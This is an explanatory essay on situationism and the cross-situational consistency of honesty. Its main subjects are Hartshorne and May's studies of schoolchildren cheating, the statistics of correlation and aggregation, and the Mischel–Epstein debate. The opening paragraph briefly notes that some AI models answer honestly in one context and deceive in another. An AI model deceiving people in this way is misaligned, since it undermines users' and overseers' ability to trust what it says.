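# Situationism and the Inconsistency of Honesty Across Situations

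## What honesty and a character trait are

Situationism is the view that people's behavior varies more with their situation than it would if they had global traits, meaning traits that show reliably across widely different situations. The word also refers to a research tradition in psychology and to the challenge some philosophers have based on it to the idea of virtue. Honesty was the tradition's first large test case. In the 1920s the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to deceive, and found that a child who cheated in one situation was often honest in another. From the late 1990s the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris drew on later experiments, most of them about helping, to argue that few people have virtues such as honesty or compassion as general character traits, and virtue theorists have been replying ever since.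 Some AI models now raise the same puzzle by answering honestly in one context and deceiving in another.

How much any of these findings prove depends on what honesty is, and on what it would mean for someone to have it consistently.

### The conduct that honesty covers

Christian Miller, a philosopher at Wake Forest University whose account of honesty is the most prominent recent one, thinks the virtue involves far more than telling the truth, which is what most people take it to mean. In an interview in the university's *Here's the truth honesty is getting harder* (2026), he said that honesty also prevents stealing, cheating, misleading, hypocrisy, self-deception and promise-breaking.

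The simplest form of dishonesty is lying, which Flattery and Miller (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, define as communicating something one believes to be false with the intention that the audience believe it. Someone can mislead by saying something true in order to create a false belief. Their example is a film hero who is an excellent shot with a pistol but, when asked about his skill, says he never had much use for one. Someone can also mislead without words, as when a salesman puts fresh paint over a car's rusty roof.

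People can cheat or steal without lying. The characters in Prospect's *From monogamy to politics, the concept of honesty is more complex* include an athlete who cheats so well that nobody suspects her, so she never has to lie about it, and a thief who never arouses suspicion. Both are dishonest, and so is a person who willfully breaks a promise for private gain.

Miller's proposal for what these acts share is a short formula. An agent acts dishonestly when she intentionally distorts the facts as she sees them, in a context she understands to be factual. She acts honestly when she does not. Each part of the formula does some work:

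- "As she sees them" makes honesty depend on belief. Someone who sincerely reports that the Earth is flat is mistaken but honest.
- "Intentionally" contrasts with "accidentally", so a distortion that springs from a subconscious motive can still be dishonest.
- The "factual" context excuses novelists and filmmakers, whose audiences do not expect a report of what happened.

The formula leaves open whether a dishonest act is wrong. Flattery and Miller count lying to the Gestapo about hidden Jews as dishonest but morally permissible, as most people would judge.

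The formula fits some of the conduct on Miller's list better than the rest. It covers cheating fairly well. Miller writes in Templeton Ideas that an athlete who takes a banned substance misrepresents her performance as the result of her own efforts. The formula is harder to apply to stealing. In an interview for Miller's Book Review's *Can We Be Honest*, Miller explained that he includes stealing to capture ordinary thinking, since most people would not call someone honest who steals from a retirement fund. That is a good reason to list theft, but it does not identify which fact a thief distorts. An embezzler falsifies the books, but a mugger who takes a wallet in plain view does not seem to distort any fact.

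In *Honesty and the Truth*, Dougherty (2024) suggests a way to narrow the gap. A cashier who hands over change expresses that the customer is due that amount, so even a wordless transaction can be true or false. This helps less with the mugger, because he does not really pretend that the wallet is his. *Property, Honesty, and Normative Resilience* raises a further difficulty. If honesty means respect for the rules of property, it is unclear whether those are the rules in force, however unjust, or only the fair ones.

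Miller calls the task of finding a common core the "Unification Challenge", and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can meet it. Dougherty is hopeful but notes, citing Rachana Kamtekar and Robert Adams, that there may be no unified account. Robert Roberts, in a talk summarized in Oxford Pastorate's *The Virtue of Honesty*, reduces Miller's five main components (truthfulness, forthrightness, fair play, respect for property and fidelity to promises) to two, truthfulness and justice. Sungwoo Um's *Honesty* (2023) confines the virtue to communication and grounds it in respect for other people's right not to be deceived.

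A good definition could settle the dispute over the concept of honesty, but not the psychological dispute over whether a single disposition produces a person's truthfulness, fair play and respect for property. Things that fall under one word may have separate causes. According to a review of Adams's book *A Theory of Virtue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Adams holds that virtues break down into separate behavioral modules. If he is right, a person could acquire one part of honesty without the others, and only observation of what people do could show how often this happens.

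### Dispositions, traits and virtues

A disposition is a tendency to act, feel or think in a certain way when certain conditions arise. *Moral Character*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a sugar cube, which is soluble even when dry because it would dissolve in water. Likewise, an honest woman alone in a room is still honest, though nothing she is doing shows it. Philosophers express a disposition as a conditional of the form "if the situation arises, the thing tends to respond in this way."

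A trait is a lasting disposition that people use to describe, predict and explain what someone does. In *Character and Consistency* (2002), a chapter of his book *Lack of Character*, Doris proposes that if a person has a trait, she will show the relevant behavior, when the situation calls for it, with a probability "markedly above chance". He does not require the behavior every time, because sporadic lapses do not disprove a trait. A probability only slightly above chance would be too low, because it would give nobody confidence in calling a person honest. Doris admits that his standard is imprecise and thinks it has to be, because people expect different things of different traits. Loyalty may demand unfailing conduct, whereas a compassionate person perhaps need only take a certain share of her opportunities to help.

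The conditional can be false of someone who has the disposition. Doris imagines a person whose friendliness never shows because crippling shyness always blocks it. Some metaphysicians think such cases prove that the conditional cannot define a disposition. Doris answers that he needs the conditional only as a standard of evidence, and that the burden of proof falls on whoever calls a person friendly when that person repeatedly fails to act friendly. The same standard applies to honesty. The parents of a habitual cheat may insist that he is honest but terrified of failing, and they may be right, but they need to provide evidence for it.

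A virtue involves more than reliable behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* describes it as a disposition to notice, value, feel, desire, choose and act in characteristic ways. Doris speaks of "intelligent dispositions" and cites John McDowell's influential view that a virtuous person is reliably sensitive to what matters ethically in her surroundings. An honest shopper who receives too much change notices the error, treats it as a reason to speak up, and is not much tempted to keep quiet.

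Honesty also depends on motive. Prospect gives the example of Ellen, whose obsession with making a good impression keeps her from ever stealing supplies from work or cheating on her taxes. Miller denies that any self-interested motive can make conduct virtuous, but he accepts several others, including love, fairness, friendship, duty and the wish to be honest. Um thinks this list is too broad. He argues that if only concern for a friend's welfare keeps someone from lying, the act expresses benevolence rather than honesty, and the same concern would be a reason to lie when a lie served the friend better.

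This disagreement matters for consistency because a person's motive helps predict when they will be dishonest. Ellen, for example, is likely to be dishonest when she is sure that nobody will know. The disagreement also limits what an experiment on cheating can establish. Frequent cheating is evidence against the virtue, but a person who doesn't cheat may have Ellen's motive or a better one.

### Stability over time and consistency across situations

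Clara, an invented pupil, collects her classmates' money for school trips. Nobody counts it before she hands it in, but she has never taken any. Every Friday she also grades her own spelling test from an answer key. On nine Fridays out of ten, she quietly corrects a few wrong answers and gives herself a higher mark.

Clara has high temporal stability, which is the degree to which someone acts similarly when the same kind of situation recurs. A teacher who had watched her for a month could predict what she would do with the next envelope of money and what she would do on the next Friday. Cross-situational consistency is the degree to which people who are more honest than others in one kind of situation are also more honest in other kinds. *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with temperance. A temperate person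 eats moderately at restaurants time after time, but people also expect moderation from her at home, at airports, with drink and in her sexual life.

Miller expects the same breadth of an honest person. In Orbiter's *The Neglected Virtue*, he describes such a person as "Honest in the courtroom, honest at the bar", and also honest at the office and at home. Doris points out that stability does not entail this breadth. He accepts that people have local traits, which are stable dispositions tied to a narrow kind of situation. He expects these to be very fine-grained, so that someone may be helpful every time in one situation and unhelpful every time in another that looks much like it. On his view, Clara could have one local trait for money and a different one for marks.

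Her conduct alone does not show why she treats the two differently. She may see the Friday mark as a private exercise that reports nothing to anyone, in which case changing it would not be dishonest under Miller's formula. Or she may think it wrong to raise the mark and do so anyway, which philosophers call akrasia.

### Rate, rank and the correlation coefficient

Clara's rate of honesty depends only on her own behavior. She is honest every time with money, but on only one Friday in ten with marks. Her rank is how her honesty compares with her classmates'. If all the others sometimes take a coin and raise their marks every Friday, Clara is the most honest child in the class in both situations, even though she falsifies her own marks on nine Fridays in ten.

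Psychologists usually measure cross-situational consistency with a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to +1. To calculate it for two tests, they take each child's distance above or below the class average on each test and divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores on that test spread. They then multiply each child's two results and average the products over the class. Children who score on the same side of the average both times raise the coefficient, while those who switch sides lower it.

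The invented figures below show how many answers out of ten each of five children falsifies on two tests. The last two columns show two possible results for the second test.

| Child | First test | Second test, same order | Second test, order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Cal | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Dot | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Eve | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Class average | 2 | 6 | 6 |
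| Correlation with first test | | +1 | 0 |

Cheating triples on the second test in both versions. In the first version, every child falsifies exactly four more answers than before, so the differences between the children's scores stay the same and the correlation is perfect. In the second version, the class cheats just as much, but a child's score on the first test does not predict her score on the second.

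Real coefficients nearly always fall in between. Suppose that *r* is 0.2 and that scores on both tests are equally spread out. If a child falsifies five fewer answers than average on the first test, the best straight-line prediction is that she will falsify one fewer than average on the second, so her honesty on the first test is only weak evidence of her honesty on the second.

A correlation coefficient describes a group, so Clara alone does not have one. It also requires that people differ. If every child is honest on one test, the children cannot be ranked on it, so there is no ranking to compare with their ranking on another. Doris similarly argues that behavior almost everyone shows in a situation is little evidence of any one person's traits. The informative situations, which he calls diagnostic, are unfavorable enough to the behavior that some people show it and others do not.

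Philosophers who ask whether someone is consistently honest usually want to know how often she is honest, and whether she can resist cheating in hard situations as well as easy ones. A correlation coefficient does not measure this. In the version of the table with the perfect correlation, Ann falsifies no answers on the first test and four in ten on the second, and nobody in the class comes near Miller's standard. Conversely, if each child falsifies at most one answer per test, and different children do so each time, the correlation could be close to zero although every child is honest nearly all the time.

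## How Hartshorne and May tested schoolchildren's honesty

Hartshorne and May wanted to find out whether moral education worked, at a time when American schools were putting great effort into it. In a dissertation on the history of character education, Fairchild (2006) writes that a businessman offered $5,000 in 1917 for the best code of morals for children, and $20,000 a year later for the best method of teaching character in public schools. By the end of the 1920s, most school systems required pupils to take part in a character development program.

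Those programs depended on teachers' assumption that a child who learned honesty in the classroom would also be honest at home and later in business. Some psychologists doubted this. Edward Thorndike of Teachers College, Columbia University, thought that educators could train a tendency only if they defined it as a specific behavior. May, who shared the doubt, told a conference in Chicago in February 1928 that habits are specific and transfer "only to situations that have elements in common". William Kilpatrick, who taught philosophy at Teachers College, told the same conference that teachers could build honesty into a child so that the right conduct would follow when the time came.

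May had three years of results when he spoke. But Thorndike, who directed the division in which Hartshorne and May worked, had published his view in 1913. Hartshorne and May therefore eventually reached a conclusion that their closest colleagues already found plausible, which is a reason to look carefully at how they reached it.

### The Character Education Inquiry

The project began in January 1923, when twelve specialists in education, religion and psychology met in New York. They recommended that someone measure children's conduct under controlled conditions, using objective laboratory methods. The Institute of Social and Religious Research took up the proposal with the Religious Education Association, and John D. Rockefeller's money paid for it. In 1924 the Institute appointed as directors May, a professor of psychology at Syracuse University, and Hartshorne, who taught religious education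 at the University of Southern California. According to Biola University's *Hugh Hartshorne*, Hartshorne was an ordained Congregational minister who spent his whole career in universities.

Teachers College gave Hartshorne and May posts and housed their project, which they named the Character Education Inquiry. The sponsors planned to fund it for three years and later paid for two more. The results filled three volumes, and the honesty tests are in the first, *Studies in Deceit* (1928). The second (1929) covers helpfulness and self-control, and the third (1930) is about how the parts of character fit together.

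Hartshorne and May tested 10,865 pupils for the study of deceit, most of them in grades five to eight. Testing took an average of four hours per pupil. The pupils came from 23 populations chosen for their variety, including expensive private schools, a village school, a crowded city school attended mostly by children of recent Russian Jewish immigrants, an orphanage, and an institution for children from broken homes. Over five years the Inquiry gave more than 170,000 tests. Croom (2015), in *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge*, counts 33 different behavioral tests, some of which measured altruism or self-control rather than honesty.

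### How the tests detected cheating, stealing and lying

Hartshorne and May first reviewed more than thirty existing tests of deception, including some that measured breathing and blood pressure, and found nearly all of them unsuitable. They listed ten requirements for a good test. Among other things, it should be a natural situation, give every child the same opportunity to deceive, arouse no suspicion, and put no more moral strain on a child than ordinary life does. The result should be unambiguous and show whether and how much a child deceived. The examiner should not deceive the child. Hartshorne and May conceded that no technique met all ten requirements, and it is hard to see how one could, since a test that arouses no suspicion has to hide its purpose.

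Hartshorne and May abandoned one of their methods for detecting copying because it did not provide clear enough evidence. They handed out two versions of a test that looked the same but had different answers, and distributed them so that nobody sat next to, in front of or behind a child with the same version. A child who copied would then give answers that were right for her neighbor's version but wrong for her own. They tried this on some sixth graders and two large university classes, but even with a seating plan, and after comparing the papers pair by pair, they could not be sure who had copied.

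The method of secretly duplicating papers worked much better:

1. The class takes an ordinary test. In one version each child reads 120 words and picks, from five choices, the word closest in meaning to each.
2. The researchers collect the papers and make an exact record of every child's answers.
3. At a later session they return the original papers unmarked, with an answer key, and ask each child to score her own. One of the Inquiry's examiners has replaced the teacher and does not supervise the scoring.
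4. They collect the papers again and compare them with the record. Each answer that a child has changed or filled in from the key counts as cheating.

Clara, the invented pupil, is in this position every Friday. The setup is useful for measuring honesty because a changed answer is hard to explain innocently and researchers can score each child by the number of changes.

In another method, double testing, children took two equivalent forms of a test, one supervised and one with a chance to cheat. If a child did far better on the unsupervised form, the researchers attributed the difference to cheating. They used this method for school subjects and for speed tests, in which children completed as many simple items as they could in a short time. A child could cheat on a speed test by adding answers after time was up, while she was supposed to be correcting her paper.

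The improbable achievement technique required no second test. The researchers gave children puzzles to solve with their eyes shut that were so difficult that success almost proved a child had peeped. For one puzzle with wooden blocks, they calculated that a child had a 1 in 4,096 chance of succeeding three times in a row without looking, or 1 in 16 for each attempt. The technique seldom misidentifies an honest child as a cheater, but it can miss a child who peeps and still fails.

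To test for stealing, the researchers left a dime in each child's box of puzzles. The dime seemed to belong to a puzzle that the examiner showed the class but did not ask anyone to solve, and the examiner never mentioned the dimes. Each child returned her own box to a large container at the front of the room. She had no reason to think anyone could trace it to her, but the researchers had numbered the boxes and handed them out by seating plan. One of their rules for such tests was that the child must feel she is stealing from a particular person or institution, not merely being clever. A missing dime proves that a child took it, but does not prove that she felt she was stealing from anyone.

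Hartshorne and May tested lying in two ways. In one, they asked children whether they had cheated on the earlier tests and compared the replies with what they already knew. Only a child who had cheated could tell this lie, so the result was not independent of the cheating tests. In the other, they asked about conduct that adults approve or disapprove of, which gave children a chance to make themselves look better than they were. They had no marked paper to check these answers against, so their evidence of lying was less direct.

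Altogether a child could have 22 opportunities to cheat in classroom work, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in work done at home. There were also three opportunities to steal and 46 questions that a child could answer falsely. Hartshorne and May acknowledged that this was a limited sample of life and said they had measured deception "only in the types of situations studied".

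Three quarters of the opportunities to cheat arose in the same place, over similar schoolwork, with much the same thing to gain. If honesty were a global trait, agreement among tests so alike should have been easy to find. The methods recorded only what children did. Hartshorne and May did not deny that motives matter, but they treated motivation as a separate problem.

### How often the children cheated, and how well the tests agreed

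Cheating was common when it looked safe. In one of the articles that Hartshorne and May published while the Inquiry was under way, collected as Hartshorne and May (1927), *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, they sorted 358 pupils by the number of times each had cheated:

| Times cheated | Pupils | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 28% |
| One | 129 | 36% |
| Two | 90 | 25% |
| Three | 33 | 9% |
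| Four | 6 | 2% |

72 percent of the children cheated at least once, but only about one in nine did so more than twice. A news item in TIME described an even stronger effect of opportunity in tests that May had reported on 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school. Only 3 percent cheated when teachers watched closely, compared with 80 percent when teachers left the room or paid little attention. At least 77 percent of these pupils must therefore have cheated in one condition and not in the other.

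Unlike these rates, the correlations between tests show how far the same children were the most honest each time. Croom reports that the average correlation between any two of the Inquiry's behavioral tests was about 0.20, so a child's rank on one test was only weak evidence of her rank on another.

Children's results correlated considerably more strongly between tests that offered nearly the same way to cheat. A child who used an answer key to improve one paper was fairly likely to use a key on a similar paper, but her use of the key was much weaker evidence of whether she would cheat on a speed test or keep a dime. This pattern fits May's claim about common elements, because the correlation fell as the situations had less in common. It also fits the distinction between temporal stability and cross-situational consistency, because repeating a nearly identical test comes close to measuring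 stability.

Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty and deceit are, in Fairchild's account of their results, "specific functions of life situations" rather than unified character traits. Under this view, which they called the doctrine of specificity, whether a child cheats depends on the situation, on what she has learned in similar situations, and on how far she understands the implications of what she is doing. They contrasted it with the idea of a "mysterious entity" inside the child that makes her honest everywhere.

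The doctrine is more moderate than it sounds, because two of its three factors, past learning and understanding, stay with the child from one situation to the next. On this view, however, they do not amount to a general disposition. Some children at the extremes were also very predictable. In one group of pupils, the researchers identified 25 who had not cheated on any of ten tests. In another group, in which each child had taken more than twenty tests, the 25 most deceptive had cheated on average at three out of every four opportunities. The average correlation of 0.20 describes the whole population, most of whom fell between these extremes.

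Whatever consistency the children showed was present by fifth grade and did not materially increase by eighth. This was evidence against the hope that schooling was gradually turning separate habits into a single trait of honesty, at least over those four years.

Some of the Inquiry's other findings are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the doctrine. More intelligent children and children from better-off homes cheated less. According to Hartshorne and May, deception also ran in families about as strongly as eye color does. If conduct depended wholly on the situation, a child's family would not help to predict it. But these influences are compatible with a low correlation, because a child's upbringing may make her slightly more honest in every situation while the particulars of each situation affect her conduct much more.

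Later researchers found more consistency when they combined scores across tests, and philosophers have used the average of 0.20 as evidence against global traits. Hartshorne and May concluded from that average that urging children to be honest has no necessary relation to what the children do, and that the usual ways of teaching ideals probably did little good and might do harm. They advised teachers to examine the situations in which children deceive, work out the honest response in each, and have the children practice it.

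### Moral knowledge and cheating

A child might cheat on one test but not on another because she does not realize that what she is doing on the first is cheating. If that were the main reason, children who knew more about right and wrong should have cheated less. In their six articles of 1926 and 1927, Hartshorne and May examined whether those children did.

Hartshorne and May wrote a series of paper-and-pencil tests of moral knowledge. In one, Comprehensions, children chose what to do in situations such as seeing a classmate cheat on an examination. In Recognitions, they decided whether an act was cheating, lying, stealing, wrong in some other way or not wrong at all. In Provocations, they read about children who had some excuse for what they did and marked the conduct right, excusable or wrong. One item concerned Helen, who notices that nearly everyone in the class is cheating on a test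 and cheats too.

The answers were hard to score because nobody could look up the correct ones. For several tests, the researchers relied on a class of sixty graduate students in education but overruled them when their answers seemed too conventional. One story in the Provocations test was about a boy who knocks down a bully for hitting a smaller child. Forty-five percent of the graduate students and 85 percent of a class of sixth graders thought this simply right, but Hartshorne and May gave full marks only for "wrong". A high score on Provocations therefore meant that a child agreed with the researchers' ideals, and a child who knew that cheating was forbidden could still score badly.

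Of the 358 pupils whose cheating appears in the table above, 322 marked Helen's conduct wrong, and 73 percent of those 322 had themselves cheated at least once. Another story was about John, who cheats to help his class win a contest. Hartshorne and May pointed out that 93 percent of the pupils who approved of John had cheated, but only 14 pupils approved, and 72 percent of the 299 who marked his act wrong had cheated too. These results do not prove that the children acted against their own judgment, since a child may condemn what Helen did and see her own case differently.

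The researchers next tried to build a test of moral opinion that would pick out cheaters. They compared the 25 pupils who had not cheated in ten tests with the 25 most deceptive, and made a scoring key from 26 of the questions that the two groups answered most differently. The key separated the groups well, but Hartshorne and May saw that this might be only because they had chosen the questions to fit these children. They therefore tried the key on new pupils, the 25 most honest and 25 most dishonest out of 500 in a suburban community. The dishonest group cheated far more than the honest one, but the difference in their moral knowledge fell just short of what the researchers required to rule out chance.

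A child's answers seemed to depend more on which school she attended than on whether she cheated. The children who had never cheated came from a private school that Hartshorne and May described as having an unusually fine moral tone. A group of the school's most honest pupils averaged 24.8 on the key, while the most honest suburban children averaged 18.8. That gap was statistically clearer than the one between honest and dishonest children within the suburb.

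### Why classes agreed more than individual children

In their last article, Hartshorne and May calculated each class's average moral knowledge and average amount of cheating, then correlated the averages across classes. The table gives their results for seven of the eight knowledge tests. Cheating here means using an answer sheet illegitimately, either during a test or while scoring one's own paper. A negative figure means that those with more moral knowledge cheated less.

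| Moral knowledge test | Correlation among individual pupils | Correlation among class averages |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Duties | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| Comprehensions | −0.18 | −0.80 |
| Provocations | −0.15 | −0.53 |
| Principles | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Applications | −0.40 | −0.49 |
| Vocabulary | −0.15 | −0.51 |

A child's score on Comprehensions barely predicted whether she would cheat, but her class's average score predicted very well how much the class cheated. Measurement error in the individual scores does not explain the gap. When Hartshorne and May corrected for it, the individual correlation only strengthened from −0.18 to −0.24.

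An invented example shows how both figures can be true. There are three classes of four children. Every child takes a test of moral knowledge, scored out of ten, and another test on which they can falsify up to ten answers. Both columns of scores list the children in the same order.

| Class | Moral knowledge | Answers falsified | Average knowledge | Average falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 3, 9, 3, 9 | 4 | 6 |
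| B | 2, 2, 8, 8 | 2, 8, 2, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3, 3, 9, 9 | 1, 7, 1, 7 | 6 | 4 |

Within each class, knowledge and cheating are unrelated. In class A, for instance, one of the two children who score 1 falsifies three answers and the other falsifies nine, and the same is true of the two who score 7. The correlation over all twelve children is about −0.07, but the class averages fall on a straight line, so the correlation among them is −1. Averaging cancels out the large differences between classmates and leaves only the small differences between classes, where more knowledge happens to go with less cheating.

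Class averages can correlate much more strongly than individual pupils' scores only if the classes differ systematically. Hartshorne and May cited a proof by the statistician Karl Pearson that if pupils are grouped at random, the group averages of two scores will correlate about as strongly as the individual scores do. Something must therefore have made classmates resemble each other.

To test whether intelligence explained the differences in cheating between classes, the researchers compared ten classes with about the same average intelligence. These classes still differed greatly in how much they cheated. Their average cheating scores on the speed tests had a standard deviation of 13 points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if pupils had been grouped at random. The researchers also ruled out age as an explanation, since it had almost no relation to the use of answer sheets.

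Hartshorne and May reasoned that if moral knowledge made children honest, it would act through each child's mind, so the individual children who knew more about right and wrong would also behave more honestly. They found hardly any such relationship. They inferred that some influence acted on the class as a whole, improving the children's answers about right and wrong and, separately, their conduct. This influence might be a tradition that had grown up among the pupils, or it might come from the teacher or the school system. They described the result as a shared code and refused to call it character, because the children had not connected what they knew with what they did. In a later summary they remarked that many a boy has separate vocabularies for Sunday school, the dinner table and the alley, and "never mixes them".

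If they were right, a child's honesty could be steady while she stayed in the same class and change when she moved to another group. That would explain why a teacher who sees her only at school might believe she has a general trait.

The evidence for the code is weaker than the evidence for inconsistency. Each class correlation in the table comes from 18 classes or fewer, and Hartshorne and May admitted that such small numbers make the figures unreliable. Intelligence also explained more than their summary suggests. When they held it constant, the class correlation for Comprehensions remained strong, at −0.73, but the one for Provocations weakened from −0.53 to −0.20, and the one for Vocabulary nearly vanished. For cheating on the speed tests, only one of the eight class correlations was significantly larger than the figure for individuals. Helpfulness, which teachers rated, fitted the theory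 better. Its correlations with moral knowledge ranged from 0.12 to 0.45 for individuals and from 0.36 to 0.76 for classes.

Home background is the most serious rival explanation. The Inquiry found that it was related to honesty and moral knowledge, and children in the same class often come from similar homes. A class in a prosperous neighborhood could have high moral knowledge scores and little cheating without any code of its own. Hartshorne and May ruled out chance, age and intelligence as explanations, but not home background. They also never measured a class's code directly. They had only the knowledge scores, which they took to reflect how well children understood what adults expected of them. They supposed that a true measure of a class's code would have correlated even more strongly with its conduct.

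## What weak correlations between honesty tests show

Both sides of the dispute over whether honesty is a trait have cited Hartshorne and May's average correlation of 0.20 between honesty tests. Doubters stress how weak it is. Defenders of traits reply that any single test is a poor measure, and that lasting differences between more and less honest children emerge once researchers add many tests together. Both sides have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about whether a child who cheats on one test and not on the next does so by chance or because she consistently treats the two situations differently.

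### Predicting one test from another

Suppose that 1,000 children take two tests, that 40 percent of them cheat on each, and that the correlation between cheating on one and cheating on the other is 0.20. If the tests were unrelated, 160 children would cheat on both. A correlation of 0.20 raises that number to 208:

| | Cheat on second test | Honest on second test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat on first test | 208 | 192 | 400 |
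| Honest on first test | 192 | 408 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Of the children who cheat on the first test, 52 percent cheat on the second, compared with 32 percent of the other children. That difference would help a school decide which group to supervise more closely, but it would be of little use to a teacher trying to predict what a particular child will do. If she predicts that every child will act as they did on the first test, she will be correct for 616 of the 1,000 children, compared with 600 if she ignores the first test and predicts that nobody will cheat.

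The 0.20 figure is an average. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, gives the range of Hartshorne and May's correlations between different measures of deception as −0.003 to 0.312. At a correlation of 0.312, 59 percent of those who cheated on the first test would cheat on the second, compared with 28 percent of the rest. At −0.003, the first test would not help predict who would cheat on the second.

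A correlation can also be low because one test tempts far more children than the other. If the 3 percent of May's Manhattan pupils who cheated under close watch were all among the 80 percent who cheated when teachers were absent or inattentive, the pupils would be as consistent as those rates allow, but the correlation between cheating in the two conditions would still be only about 0.09. Scoring how much each child cheats, rather than whether she does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because nearly all the scores on a test that tempts hardly anyone will be zero.

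### Adding tests together

Aggregation means combining many measurements so that the chance errors in each tend to cancel out. A child may stay honest on one test because the examiner walks past, and cheat on another because she is tired and wants to finish. Over twenty tests, such accidents raise her total about as often as they lower it.

Two British psychologists, Charles Spearman and William Brown, independently published a formula for this effect in 1910:

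*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of tests and *r* is the average correlation between them. *R* is the reliability of the total, which is the expected correlation between children's totals on these tests and their totals on *n* other tests of the same sort.

The formula can be derived by scaling every test so that its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is 1. The total of *n* tests then has a variance of *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*, because each test contributes 1 and each ordered pair of different tests contributes *r*. The totals of two separate batteries of *n* tests have a covariance of *n*²*r*, because each test in one battery pairs with each test in the other, and each pair contributes *r*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the totals, and canceling *n* gives the formula.

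For five tests with an average correlation of 0.20, the reliability is (5 × 0.20) / (1 + 4 × 0.20) = 1 / 1.8, or about 0.56. The last column below shows how well the same total predicts a child's score on one more test.

| Number of tests | Reliability of the total | Correlation of the total with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

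A child's total on twenty tests therefore predicts her total on twenty more well, but it only modestly predicts what she will do on the next one. Even with an unlimited number of tests, the correlation between her total and a single new test would not exceed 0.45, the square root of 0.20.

Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley made the general case for aggregation in *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity* (1983). They argued that psychologists had mistaken the weakness of single measurements for inconsistency in the people measured. One of their examples was a correlation of 0.52 between two batteries of cheating tests, which is compatible with a much lower correlation between single tests. If single tests correlate at 0.20 on average, the formula gives about 0.52 for two batteries of four or five tests each.

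High reliability therefore does not require much consistency. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, note that whenever the average correlation between situations is above zero, researchers can obtain a very high correlation between totals by including enough situations. Even with an average of only 0.05, a battery of 76 tests would have a reliability of 0.80. Its results would be good evidence that children differ in how much they cheat overall, but very poor evidence that a child who resists one temptation will resist another.

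### The search for a common factor

Some researchers reanalyzed the Inquiry's correlations to see whether a single underlying factor could produce them. In *General and Specific Factors in Character*, Maller (1934) used Spearman's tetrad difference method, which takes four tests at a time. If one common factor is the only thing that connects the tests, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 times that between tests 3 and 4 should equal the correlation between tests 1 and 3 times that between tests 2 and 4.

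For example, suppose four tests correlate with a common factor at 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Each pair of tests then correlates at the product of their two figures, so tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.30 and tests 3 and 4 at 0.12. Multiplying these gives 0.036. Tests 1 and 3 correlate at 0.24 and tests 2 and 4 at 0.15, which also gives 0.036. The difference between the two products is zero, as it should be if there is only one factor.

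Maller concluded that the measures shared a common factor. This counts against the strictest form of the doctrine of specificity, on which a child's separate habits have nothing in common. But the tetrad method tests only whether one factor is enough to explain a set of correlations, and that factor can be weak. If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.20, a single factor explains the correlations perfectly. Maller's correlations also came from measures of several aspects of character, so the factor need not be honesty. A child who is eager to please adults, or who is good at controlling her impulses, might do somewhat better on all the measures.

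In *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963), Roger Burton reanalyzed the honesty tests, dropped the least reliable ones, and found a general factor in the rest. Researchers have estimated that the largest factor, or first component, accounts for roughly 35 to 40 percent of the variance across honesty tests.

The first component's share of the variance is easy to misread because it is never zero. With six uncorrelated tests, it is still a sixth, or 17 percent. If every pair correlates at 0.20, it is 33 percent. A share of 35 to 40 percent therefore requires an average correlation of only 0.22 to 0.28 among six tests. This share is another way of expressing the same weak correlations, so it isn't further evidence of consistency.

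Burton explained the general factor by proposing that children generalize honesty along two gradients. One is the physical similarity of situations, so a child who has learned not to use an answer key in arithmetic will probably not use one in spelling either. The other is similarity of meaning. A child who has learned to think of both copying answers and keeping a stray dime as dishonest may treat them alike even though they look different.

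Hartshorne and May's theory of common elements already covered physical similarity between situations. Burton added that honesty could also become more general through the concepts a child learns. His account allows honesty to be more general in some people than in others, since children differ in which acts they learn to group together.

### Mischel's critique and Epstein's reply

In 1968, the American psychologist Walter Mischel extended the argument from honesty to personality as a whole in *Personality and Assessment*. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) looks back on that book and the debate it started. For the book, Mischel had reviewed decades of studies and found that people's rank on almost any dimension of social behavior changed considerably from one kind of situation to another.

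One of his examples is a study Theodore Newcomb published in 1929. Newcomb kept daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much each boy talked at meals and how often he played alone. He wanted to measure extraversion, and was shocked to find an average correlation of about 0.14 across situations. So honesty was not unusually inconsistent. According to Krahé, Mischel found good evidence of consistency only in some areas of intellectual functioning.

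Many psychologists read the book as an attempt to abolish their field, but Mischel says he meant that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong place. They assumed that a person with more of a trait would show more of the matching behavior in every situation, and treated every departure from that pattern as a failure of the trait or of the measurement.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that the measurement was at fault. He argued that a trait is a tendency that shows over a sufficient sample of occasions, so nobody should expect it to predict a single act. In one of four studies that Krahé describes, people recorded their emotions every day for a month. For pleasant emotions, the average correlation between the first day and the second was 0.36. When Epstein averaged each person's reports over the odd days and over the even days, the correlation between the two averages was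 0.88. This is close to the 0.89 that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for averages of fifteen days.

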